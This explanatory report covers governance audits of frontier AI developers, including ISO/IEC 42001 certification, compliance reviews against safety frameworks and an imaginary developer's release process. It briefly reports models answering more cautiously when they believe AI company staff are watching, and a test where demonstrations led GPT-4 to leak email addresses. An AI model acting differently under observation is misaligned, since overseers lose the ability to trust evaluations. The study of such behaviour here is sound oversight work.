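# Governance Audits of AI Developers: Auditing Risk Management and Safety Decisions

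## What a governance audit examines

A governance audit of an AI developer is a structured examination of how the organisation makes, records and oversees its safety decisions. The auditor reads policies, minutes and test reports and interviews the people who wrote them. The auditor tries to find out who spotted a risk, who had the power to stop a release, and what those people knew when they let it go ahead. Testing what the model can do is a separate job, usually done by other specialists.

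Auditors have done this kind of work for decades in corporate IT and safety engineering, but they have only recently applied it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that regulate these companies set their own thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending. The main worry is catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, for example because a model helps someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or because its developer loses control of it.

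### One release, from first worry to boardroom

Take an imaginary developer, Larkfield, which has finished training a new model and wants to sell access to it in four weeks.

Suppose a biologist on the staff notices that the model is good at working out why a laboratory procedure failed, which is help that a would-be weapon maker with little training lacks. She enters this in the risk register, the company's maintained list of risks, where each entry has an owner, a rating, a status and a set of controls (safeguards meant to limit the risk). An auditor would check the date of the entry and whether its owner has the budget and authority to act on it. The auditor would also look for risks missing from the register, which is harder because a risk nobody thought of leaves no record.

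Larkfield next tests the model for dangerous capabilities. Its safety framework is a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. Under this policy, a model needs extra protection if it gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. The testers write a plan, run the test and report a result just under that threshold. They should keep the plan, the raw results and a record of the exact model version. The auditor checks whether the plan was written before the results came in, whether the tested version is the one Larkfield will sell, and whether the testers tried hard to draw out everything the model can do or stopped once the result looked low enough.

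The result is only just under the line, so Larkfield adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions and a team that reviews suspicious accounts. It documents how each safeguard addresses the risk and includes results from people who tried to get around it. Auditors assess a control's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone used it as intended, separately from its operation, meaning whether it is actually running. For example, the filter may stop nearly every attack in the test, but engineers may have switched it off for the large customers who complained about it.

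A safety advisory group then reads the file and recommends release. The group should keep the papers it received, the minutes of its meetings and a record of any dissent. An auditor would ask how long members had to read the file and whether they have ever advised against a release. Suppose a tester thinks the biology test understated the model's ability. The escalation path is how her concern reaches someone with the power to act on it, and an auditor would want to see a real case in which a concern reached such a person.

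An executive must now decide whether the model passes the release gate, a point at which a model may not proceed to internal use or release until named people approve. Real companies have versions of this. In NVIDIA's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises it, a model in the second-highest of five risk classes needs approval from a business unit leader, and one in the highest class needs it from an independent committee. An auditor might ask whether that business unit leader also has a sales target, which could bias the decision. Larkfield's executive approves the model on condition that the account-review team is fully staffed by launch. The sign-off record is the dated evidence of who approved what, on which information and with which conditions. An auditor would also check whether anyone confirmed on launch day that the team was fully staffed.

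Finally, the executive reports to the board, and a board paper and minutes record this. Timing matters because directors can do little about a near-threshold result if they hear of it a week after launch. The content of the report is also important, since directors learn more from a paper that includes the test result and the tester's dissent than from a slide with a green tick.

Following this one release from start to finish, with the people and records involved, is called a walkthrough. The auditor does not need access to the model.

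### How this differs from testing a model

*Auditing large language models* (2023) introduced a distinction between governance, model and application audits that much later work relies on. Governance audits cover the organisation that builds the model. Model audits cover the model's capabilities and limits before anyone builds products on it. Application audits cover a product in use, such as a chatbot that a drug company has built on Larkfield's model, and continue for as long as people use it. The paper sets three minimum tasks for a governance audit: review whether the company's structures are adequate, create a record of how it developed the model, and map who is responsible for what.

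According to the paper, governance audits directly affect malicious use and leaks of sensitive information. They would have only an indirect effect on most of the other harms it considers, such as discrimination and misinformation, which would be addressed mainly by model and application audits.

The value of a test result also depends on the decision somebody makes with it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model a company uses only internally can cause harm, which a check of public products would miss. They conclude that isolated tests of models, however rigorous, cannot support claims about the safety of a whole company.

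### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a process is well designed, whether people followed it, and whether it made anyone safer are separate questions. Much of the disagreement about governance audits comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

Larkfield could do well on any one of them and badly on the rest. If its biology threshold is so high that no plausible model would cross it, the process is bad even if staff follow it exactly. If the threshold is sensible but the advisory group gets a two-hundred-page file the night before it meets, the process is well designed but not really followed. The design and its execution can also both be sound while the danger stays the same, because the test itself is misleading. In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models answer more cautiously when they believe they are talking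 to an AI company's employees (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effect was small on average, but even good record-keeping would not reveal it.

These questions also require different evidence. Whether the design is good is a matter of expert judgement, while records and interviews can show whether people followed it. Determining whether it makes anyone safer would require data on outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare to provide enough.

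A governance audit can be a compliance review, in which the auditor checks whether the developer did what its own framework or the law requires, or an adequacy review, in which the auditor judges whether the framework and its execution are good enough to keep risk acceptable. Neither measures safety directly. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that outside reviews probably make companies stick to their frameworks more closely, and cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. This evidence is about following the process, not about safety itself. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) estimate that better frameworks could improve safety substantially. They explicitly assume that better frameworks go with lower risk, which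 is plausible but has not yet been shown.

### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first framework that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Governments were asking for something looser at the time. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their models can do. The commitments did not require companies to specify in advance which test result would stop a release, and they assign no one to check whether companies keep their promises.

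Safety frameworks spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish them before the next summit, in France in early 2025, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below them. They were much vaguer about outside checks. In the full text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks.

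The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had a framework. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one. METR found that all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine define capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

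Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a company follows its framework, partly because of the wording. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and companies have revised their texts since (Anthropic did so in February 2026), so the exact scores matter less than the cause that Stelling and colleagues identify. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and often leave unclear who has the final say. With wording like this, it is hard to establish that a company has broken its commitment.

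Clear promises can also be hard to check, because the evidence is held inside the company. Stelling and colleagues give the case of xAI, which had committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the customary public summary of such results. Outsiders noticed because model cards are public, but most of what a framework covers, such as who saw which test result before signing, happens in private. A company may also do more than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is doing less than it promised or more than it has published. Homewood and colleagues point out that many insiders have the same problem, since directors, senior managers and staff on other projects also depend on what the people running the process choose to tell them.

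Companies' past record gives some reason to check whether they keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no standardised external audits of frameworks existed as of early 2026.

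### Who may do the auditing

Internal audit is a unit inside the company that checks its governance and controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. Its staff know where the records are and can ask for them at any time. But they work for the same company as the people they examine, and managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored do not mention internal audit.

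A company can hire an outside firm instead. Homewood and colleagues consider large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and security auditors, and suggest pairing an accounting firm with a specialist evaluator. This makes sense because accountants know how to test a control but may not know what a dangerous biology result looks like. An obvious difficulty is that the company being audited pays the auditor. Demand is still about to rise, because the six companies in the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

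Non-profit evaluators are another option. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The terms of such an arrangement determine how much the team learns and how much of that the public hears. Under an older arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Both reviews concern particular risks, and neither is a full audit of who makes which decisions.

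A regulator can also act as the auditor, and it can have legal powers that no contractor has. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a system in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. The weak point of regulators is expertise, and Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed.

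Krywko notes that auditors have no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Writers on these audits disagree about what that standard should be, and some doubt that one would help.

### Four views of what the audit is for

The least demanding proposal is to certify the management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and review cycles an organisation uses to direct an activity. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already sets requirements for AI management systems. At Larkfield, a certifier would check that each risk has an owner, that someone reviews the register on schedule and that managers fix the faults these reviews find. The certifier would not have to decide how much help with biology is too much, so this work can start now. For the same reason, Larkfield could be certified with an absurd threshold if its records were in order.

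Others would use compliance reviews, which check whether a company has kept its own commitments. Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had both committed to commissioning them. The company wrote the commitments, so it can hardly call them an unfair standard. The findings can also be concrete. Larkfield promised to run a test before release, for example, and the dates show whether it did. But the company can also rewrite its commitments, and a developer that expects a strict reviewer has a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely.

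Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. They grade these audits by AI Assurance Levels, four steps of rising confidence in the findings. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". An auditor of this kind might rerun Larkfield's biology test and decide that the company kept every promise but still should not have released the model. Besides access to closely guarded information, such an audit requires auditors who understand the work about as well as the staff do, and some agreement on what counts as "good enough", which experts do not yet have.

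Sceptics distrust process audits altogether. They say companies produce records for the auditor, the auditor approves them, and everyone relaxes although the risk hasn't changed. Advocates accept part of this criticism. Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security among the dangers of their own proposal, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise. Placing auditors among a developer's staff may not help either. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls that plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". If the sceptics are right, Larkfield's tidy file could be worse than no file, because without it the directors might have asked more questions.

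## The case for certifying the management system

Certification is the only kind of governance audit that a developer can already buy as a standard service. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, and any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, from a sole trader to a company training frontier models. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the firms that do the auditing.

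Supporters like certification partly because it makes companies comparable. Safety frameworks are hard to compare because each developer writes its own. Certified companies must all meet the same numbered requirements, so an auditor who has examined one knows where to look in another. ISO (2025) makes a similar case for the companion standard, arguing that customers can trust the results only if auditors have specialised knowledge and clear rules.

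The auditors are also supervised, unlike a consultant whom Larkfield hires to review its safety process. An accreditation body accredits certification bodies, the firms that audit companies and issue certificates, and checks their work. In the United States, this is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists both standards among its requirements.

A certifier also comes back at least once a year and can suspend the certificate if the company no longer meets the standard. A one-off review might find Larkfield's account-review team fully staffed in March, but nobody would look again in October.

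It is also fairly easy to adopt. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO's other management standards, so a company that already holds the information security certificate, ISO/IEC 27001, has most of what it needs. SureCloud, a compliance software vendor, estimates in *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* that such a company can be ready in 90 days, and one starting from scratch in four to six months. The short timeline helps uptake but leaves little time to change how a company makes decisions, so some of those 90 days are presumably spent documenting what people already do.

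### What a certified company has to do

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reprints without changes. Under clause 4, Larkfield would first work out whom its AI affects and what they expect, and decide which part of the company the management system covers. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns roles and authority. Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what matters for safety. Clause 7 covers resources, competent staff and control of documents, and under clause 8 Larkfield carries out what it planned. It then checks itself through measurement, internal audit and a management review (clause 9), and corrects the faults it finds (clause 10).

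The planning clause requires a risk assessment, an impact assessment and risk treatment. Schellman, a certification body, describes the risk assessment as a documented process that estimates the likelihood and impact of AI-related risks and compares them with the company's own risk criteria, which define how much risk it will accept. The impact assessment covers what a system could do to individuals, groups and society. The company then treats the risks by choosing controls to bring each one within its criteria.

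Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, under nine objectives, for companies to choose from. As Mohandas explains, none is mandatory in itself. The company must instead write a Statement of Applicability that justifies including or excluding each one. For example, Larkfield might exclude a control on suppliers because it buys in no AI components. This requirement is useful because it turns an omission that would otherwise go unnoticed into a written decision, with a reason that an auditor can question.

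### From first audit to recertification

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and assess whether the company is ready. For the certifier LRQA, this visit takes about two days and includes a discussion of business context with top management, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. In stage 2, the auditors test whether the system works in practice by interviewing staff, watching processes and checking records, but only for a sample of cases.

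Stage 2 has a further objective that considerably strengthens the supporters' case. Auditors must confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses to vet certifiers. If Larkfield made its safety framework and release gate part of the management system, a certifier would have grounds to check whether the executive signed before launch. Certification can therefore include some of the work of a compliance review, but Larkfield decides what goes into the management system.

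When auditors find a fault, they record a nonconformity, which must identify the requirement and the evidence. Suppose Larkfield's procedure requires every risk to have an owner, but two serious risks have none. The auditor records this but may not suggest a cause or a solution, because an auditor who suggested the solution would later be judging their own work. The certifier must verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected before it grants a certificate. If it can't verify the correction within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept a plan to correct it.

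People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to certify. The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a full recertification audit in the third. The surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but they must cover internal audits, earlier nonconformities, complaints and any changes. The company must also report major changes without delay, including changes among key decision-makers, and the certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. If the company fails persistently or seriously, or refuses the visits, the certifier must suspend the certificate. It must restore the certificate if the company resolves the problem, and withdraw it or narrow its scope if the company misses the certifier's deadline.

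Yearly visits are better suited to factories than to frontier developers. If Larkfield released a model every three months, the certifier would arrive after four releases. It might find that one of the release decisions went badly and make Larkfield fix its process, but it has no role in approving releases and no duty to monitor them as they happen.

### Who may issue a certificate

ISO/IEC 42006 is strictest about conflicts of interest. According to NABCB's checklist, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, nor may it carry out their internal audits, even under another name. If a related firm has consulted for the client, a recognised remedy is to wait two years before certifying. These rules stop certifiers from selling advice to the clients they certify, but the client still pays for certification, so the certifier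 has a financial incentive to keep its business.

The competence rules are more modest. Each auditor needs a university education or its equivalent, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work with AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent supervised experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and impact assessment, and be able to trace serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) justifies specific criteria on the ground that this certification market is new.

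This is probably a sensible bar for most companies that use AI, but it is low for catastrophic risk. Someone could meet every individual requirement and still be unable to judge a biological weapons test or an experiment on whether a model evades its developer's control. The certifier must also define the knowledge needed for each client, and it can bring in technical experts, who may advise the auditors but not act as auditors. A good certifier could therefore assemble a strong team for Larkfield, but the standard leaves much of that to the certifier's judgement.

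Audit time depends on the number of people whose work falls within the management system and on the company's role. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) requires certifiers to use the method in ISO/IEC 42006, and Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* reproduces the figures for up to 175 people. A "producer" in this scheme is responsible for the whole life of an AI system, from design to deployment. These are some of the figures, in auditor days:

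| People in scope | Producer | Developer or provider | Multiple roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A company with ten people and multiple roles thus gets about five hours of audit per person, assuming an eight-hour day. With 175 people, it gets 48 minutes per person. Some decline makes sense, because a process that a hundred people share needs only one examination. Certifiers must also consider the client's complexity and product risks when they set the time. Still, the larger company's seventeen and a half days have to cover everything from document control to complaints, and carefully reading the evidence behind one dangerous-capability test could take several days.

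### Which developers hold one

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to have one. Schellman issued it under ANAB accreditation. Anthropic (2025) called it "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks from its AI systems. The announcement mentions policies for design, development and deployment but does not define the certified scope. A later Anthropic help article lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API (the interface that lets other companies' software use its models), and refers users of consumer plans elsewhere. Neither text lists sites or exclusions, or says whether the certificate covers model training or models that Anthropic uses only internally. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry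 Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope either.

Microsoft's certificate appears narrower. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, announced that it covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which are assistants for office work. Both ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so the certificate concerned how Microsoft managed two products whose models another company had trained.

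OpenAI does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, reports the status of eight enterprise products against SOC 2 (a security and confidentiality report), the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds two cloud standards and describes the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as covering the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. A scope defined by products suits business customers, who want to know that the service they are buying is sound, but a person worried about catastrophic risk would rather see it include the training cluster and the internal models.

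This makes comparison between companies harder than supporters suggest. Both Anthropic and Microsoft have met ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate for an office assistant and a certificate for the company that trains the underlying model would be evidence about very different things. Asking the certifier partly solves this. Certifiers must disclose a client's certified scope and whether the certificate is still valid on request, except in rare cases such as a security concern, but they keep the audit report confidential.

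### What it shows about catastrophic risk

A certificate is good evidence that, within the stated scope, a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the faults that others find. These practices are worth having, and some developers might not manage them. The certificate is much weaker evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low.

The main reason is that the company chooses its own risk criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no capability threshold and no rule for when to stop training or withhold a model. Its introduction leaves companies free to combine other frameworks with their own experience, and says the text "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Larkfield could decide to accept any biological risk short of a model designing a new pathogen unaided. An auditor might think this reckless, but would struggle to name a requirement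 Larkfield had broken if it had documented the criterion, obtained approval for it and applied it consistently.

Besides reviewing documents, certifiers aim to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the company has identified the controls that its risk assessment makes necessary. Such an audit would catch a company that rated a risk as severe and then did nothing. But the Bureau of Indian Standards text defines effectiveness as the extent to which a company carries out planned activities and achieves planned results, so a company that plans too little can still be fully effective in this sense.

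Scope is the other large gap. In ISO/IEC 42001, when only part of a larger entity is inside the management system, "organization" means that part alone. ISO/IEC 42006 limits how far a company can exploit this by requiring the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment covers connections to services outside it. A certifier should therefore object if Larkfield certified its chatbot and ignored where the model came from. But covering a connection in a risk assessment demands less than opening the training team to audit. A model that Larkfield never sells might not count as part of the certified system, although Larkfield's engineers could be using it every day with access to the company's most sensitive code.

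The rules for certifiers also limit what a company may claim. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the company may not imply that a product has been certified. An AI developer may therefore say that its management system is certified, but not that its model is certified safe.

### An impact assessment at Larkfield

Annex A.5, on impact assessment, is probably the part of the annex most relevant to catastrophic risk. Larkfield needs a process for assessing how its systems could affect people and society, and must keep the results. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a guide from a software vendor, suggests verifying that a documented process exists, that the company has applied it to the systems in scope, and that staff review the assessment when a system changes.

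Larkfield's auditor picks the new model and asks for its file. The file contains a twelve-page assessment dated three weeks before launch. One page covers biological misuse, rates it "severe but unlikely", and lists the filter and the account-review team as safeguards. The author can explain the rating, a manager has approved it, and the Statement of Applicability includes the control. The auditor then checks whether the assessment covers the version that was released. According to the guide, most organisations are weakest here, because they write assessments for certification and do not update them when the model changes. If Larkfield assessed the April version and sold the May one, the auditor has found a fault that could matter a great deal.

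But even if the versions match and the auditor is satisfied, the audit hasn't shown how much the model helps a novice make a weapon. The rating "unlikely" might come from a careful experiment or from a half-hour meeting. The auditor can find out which, and a demanding one would. But the auditor would not normally repeat an experiment or judge whether the testers drew out everything the model can do.

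Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work at the auditing company Eticas, argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that requirements like the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 presuppose measurable criteria that auditors then have to supply themselves. Their example of what measurement adds is a test for leakage of personal data from an early version of GPT-4. The test places email addresses in the model's context and checks how often the model reveals them. With no example to imitate, it revealed none. After one demonstration of a model giving an address away, it revealed them in 51% of trials, and after three, in 84%. They convert each rate to a severity score from 0 to 5 and grade the system on its worst result, which here gives an E, the lowest grade.

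An impact assessment recording that "the model refuses to disclose personal data" would have been accurate for the first test and badly wrong for the other two. The same could happen with Larkfield's biology test if the model refuses a polite question but answers a persistent user. The example has limits. The disclosure rates come from a published benchmark, the company sells this kind of audit, and leaked email addresses are much easier to count than help towards a weapon. Measurement also still requires judgement, since Galdon Clavell and colleagues had to decide for themselves which rates count as severe, and they call those severity bands a first pass.

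### Certification as a floor

Supporters can accept nearly all of this and reply that certification is a minimum standard. A fire inspection is useful even though it doesn't prove that a building is well designed. On this view, a developer that cannot keep its risk register up to date should not be running a more ambitious safety process, and certification identifies such developers cheaply. Certification can also become more demanding later. ISO/IEC 42006 lets certifiers compare a client with controls beyond Annex A, and it allows for certification schemes that incorporate ISO/IEC 42001 and add their own requirements.

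Most of Europe now has the common standard that supporters want. The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European Standard on 13 March 2026, without changing the text, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. The national standards bodies of 34 countries had until September to adopt it.

However, adoption does not make the certificate proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a company is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written for the law and cited by the European Commission in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies have been drafting separate standards for this purpose, including prEN 18286 on quality management, which they released for public comment in October 2025, and prEN 18228 on risk management. A general standard that lets each company set its own objectives was not enough,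 because the Act addresses the harm a particular system could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The drafting partly supports both sides. It shows that standards bodies can build stricter requirements around a management system, as supporters say, but also that the general standard needed them and that they take time. According to SureCloud, the Act's obligations for high-risk systems have been deferred and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those obligations mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Even finished standards on quality and risk management for high-risk systems would therefore not give Larkfield a biology threshold.

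To cover catastrophic risk, a certification scheme would have to include training and internal use in its scope, set at least some risk criteria that the company cannot change, and require auditors who can judge the tests. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prevent this, but a certifier who did all of it would in effect be carrying out an adequacy review.

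## The case for checking developers against their own safety frameworks

A safety framework usually sets capability thresholds, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, so a compliance review has more to check. Homewood and colleagues made the fullest proposal for such reviews in May 2025. They call them "reviews" because "audit" usually refers to legal obligations or to more formal work that gives greater confidence.

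The best argument for a compliance review is that it doesn't require prior agreement on how safe is safe enough. Experts may disagree for years about how much help with biology a model should be allowed to give, but they should all agree on whether Larkfield ran a test by the date it promised.

The finding also matters to people who want much stricter rules, because a better framework does little in a company that ignores the one it has. Someone needs to check whether written rules change what staff do.

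### Six choices about the review

Homewood and colleagues divide the proposal into six practical questions and sketch three sets of answers. The "Big Four" in their scheme are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts from several fields |
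| What evidence do they use? | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also walkthroughs, test results and system logs |
| How do they rate compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key stakeholders | A summary, with detailed results for key stakeholders |
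| What happens after a failure? | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until a broader set of key areas complies |
| When? | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

All three versions start with an accounting firm because these firms rate highly on four of the five criteria that Homewood and colleagues use: risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling sensitive information. They are weak on the fifth, knowledge of AI. Evaluation firms such as METR have deep knowledge of frontier models but no record of compliance reviews.

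The choice of rating method probably matters most. A reviewer can grade the framework's sentences directly, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation, or translate each promise into controls. For example, a company might promise that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable) will stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as naming two staff members to monitor it, reviewing the possible threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls and records a yes or no for each.

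They also consider a maturity scale, which grades a process on five levels from improvised to best in class. A company that promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities would be at level one if it barely did so, and at level three if it did so consistently and managers used the results. They leave this method out of all three versions because a compliance review needs only one pass mark.

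People would learn very little from the minimalist version. An accounting firm would read the organisation chart and board minutes and grade some loosely worded promises, and the company could then announce that it had been reviewed. Homewood and colleagues concede that high-level documents may not reveal gaps between policy and practice. They defend the simpler versions as feasible for a company's first review, which is reasonable, but a customer who reads the announcement may not realise how little the reviewer saw.

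Even the comprehensive version leaves the company a good deal of control. The company decides in advance which areas are "key" and which actions would wait, and it may ignore findings it disagrees with. If the reviewer found that Larkfield's advisory group had never seen the biology results, Larkfield could dispute the finding and release the model on schedule.

The timing of audits also involves a trade-off. Staff may behave better for a few weeks around a scheduled audit and then go back to their old habits. An audit before each major release would prompt that better behaviour when it is most useful, but it could delay the release, so companies are likely to resist it.

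### Benefits and costs

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to reassure people inside and outside the company, as well as improve compliance. Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers, so a board might learn about those problems from the report. Reviews could also reassure competitors. Some frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what other companies have already released, and a developer that believes its rivals are cutting corners has a reason to do the same. Credible evidence that a rival follows its own rules could ease some of the pressure to lower standards.

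Homewood and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Reviewers see sensitive material, and the paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved third parties of some kind. Reviews take money and management time, and because part of the expense is fixed, they burden small developers more. Reviewers have the same financial reason as certifiers to keep a client happy. Staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements, and the company's lawyers may worry that a record of known, unaddressed harms would help someone sue for negligence.

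Other industries have partial remedies for most of these problems. Companies can log which files a reviewer opens, offer anonymous interviews and avoid reviewers who sell them other services. The last remedy is hard to reconcile with the proposal, because the evaluation firms that understand frontier models best may already be testing the company's models. Homewood and colleagues count these relationships as an advantage but also list paid model evaluations as a possible conflict of interest.

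### Turning a promise into a test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, contains both testable and untestable clauses. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises "quarterly updates to the Board" on reports from staff that the company may have broken the policy, whether or not an investigation confirmed them.

A reviewer could turn this into the criterion that, in every quarter since the policy took effect, the directors received an update covering each report made since the previous update. The evidence would be the reporting system's log, the investigation files, and the dated board papers and minutes. If the log held seven reports and only six appeared in the board papers, the reviewer would have an objective finding. Because the policy gives staff more than one person to report to, the reviewer should also ask each of those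 people about reports that were never logged.

The clause doesn't make clear whether the directors should receive a note saying so when a quarter has no reports, or nothing at all. The reviewer and the company should agree on one reading before anyone looks at the records.

The same paragraph of the policy also promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when a report proves justified, which is harder to test. Suppose a manager skipped a required safety test and the company responded with an email reminder. The reviewer can confirm that the company sent the email, but to call that response a breach of the policy, the reviewer would have to say what a proportional response would have been, and the policy gives no scale for judging that.

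Another clause is even harder to check. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which periodically assess how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. These reports must document evaluations by the company and by external parties "as appropriate". A report with no outside evaluations satisfies this if the company thought none was appropriate. About the only way to prove a breach would be to find a memo in which the company decided that an outside evaluation was appropriate, and then show that it didn't arrange one.

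Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional wording with conditions. Larkfield, for example, could promise that if a model scores within a tenth of the biology threshold, an outside laboratory will repeat the test before release. They also suggest that reviewers list any commitments too vague to assess. This would be useful because readers would interpret "forty commitments met, none broken" very differently if they knew that the reviewer could not judge another twenty-five.

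### How much the frameworks promise

A compliance review can only hold a developer to what its framework promises, and Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the twelve published frameworks promise. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can challenge a specific score.

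Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. This is mildly encouraging, since most developers could greatly improve their governance promises by copying their competitors.

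Scores for independent oversight were especially low. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic received 75% on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft received 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

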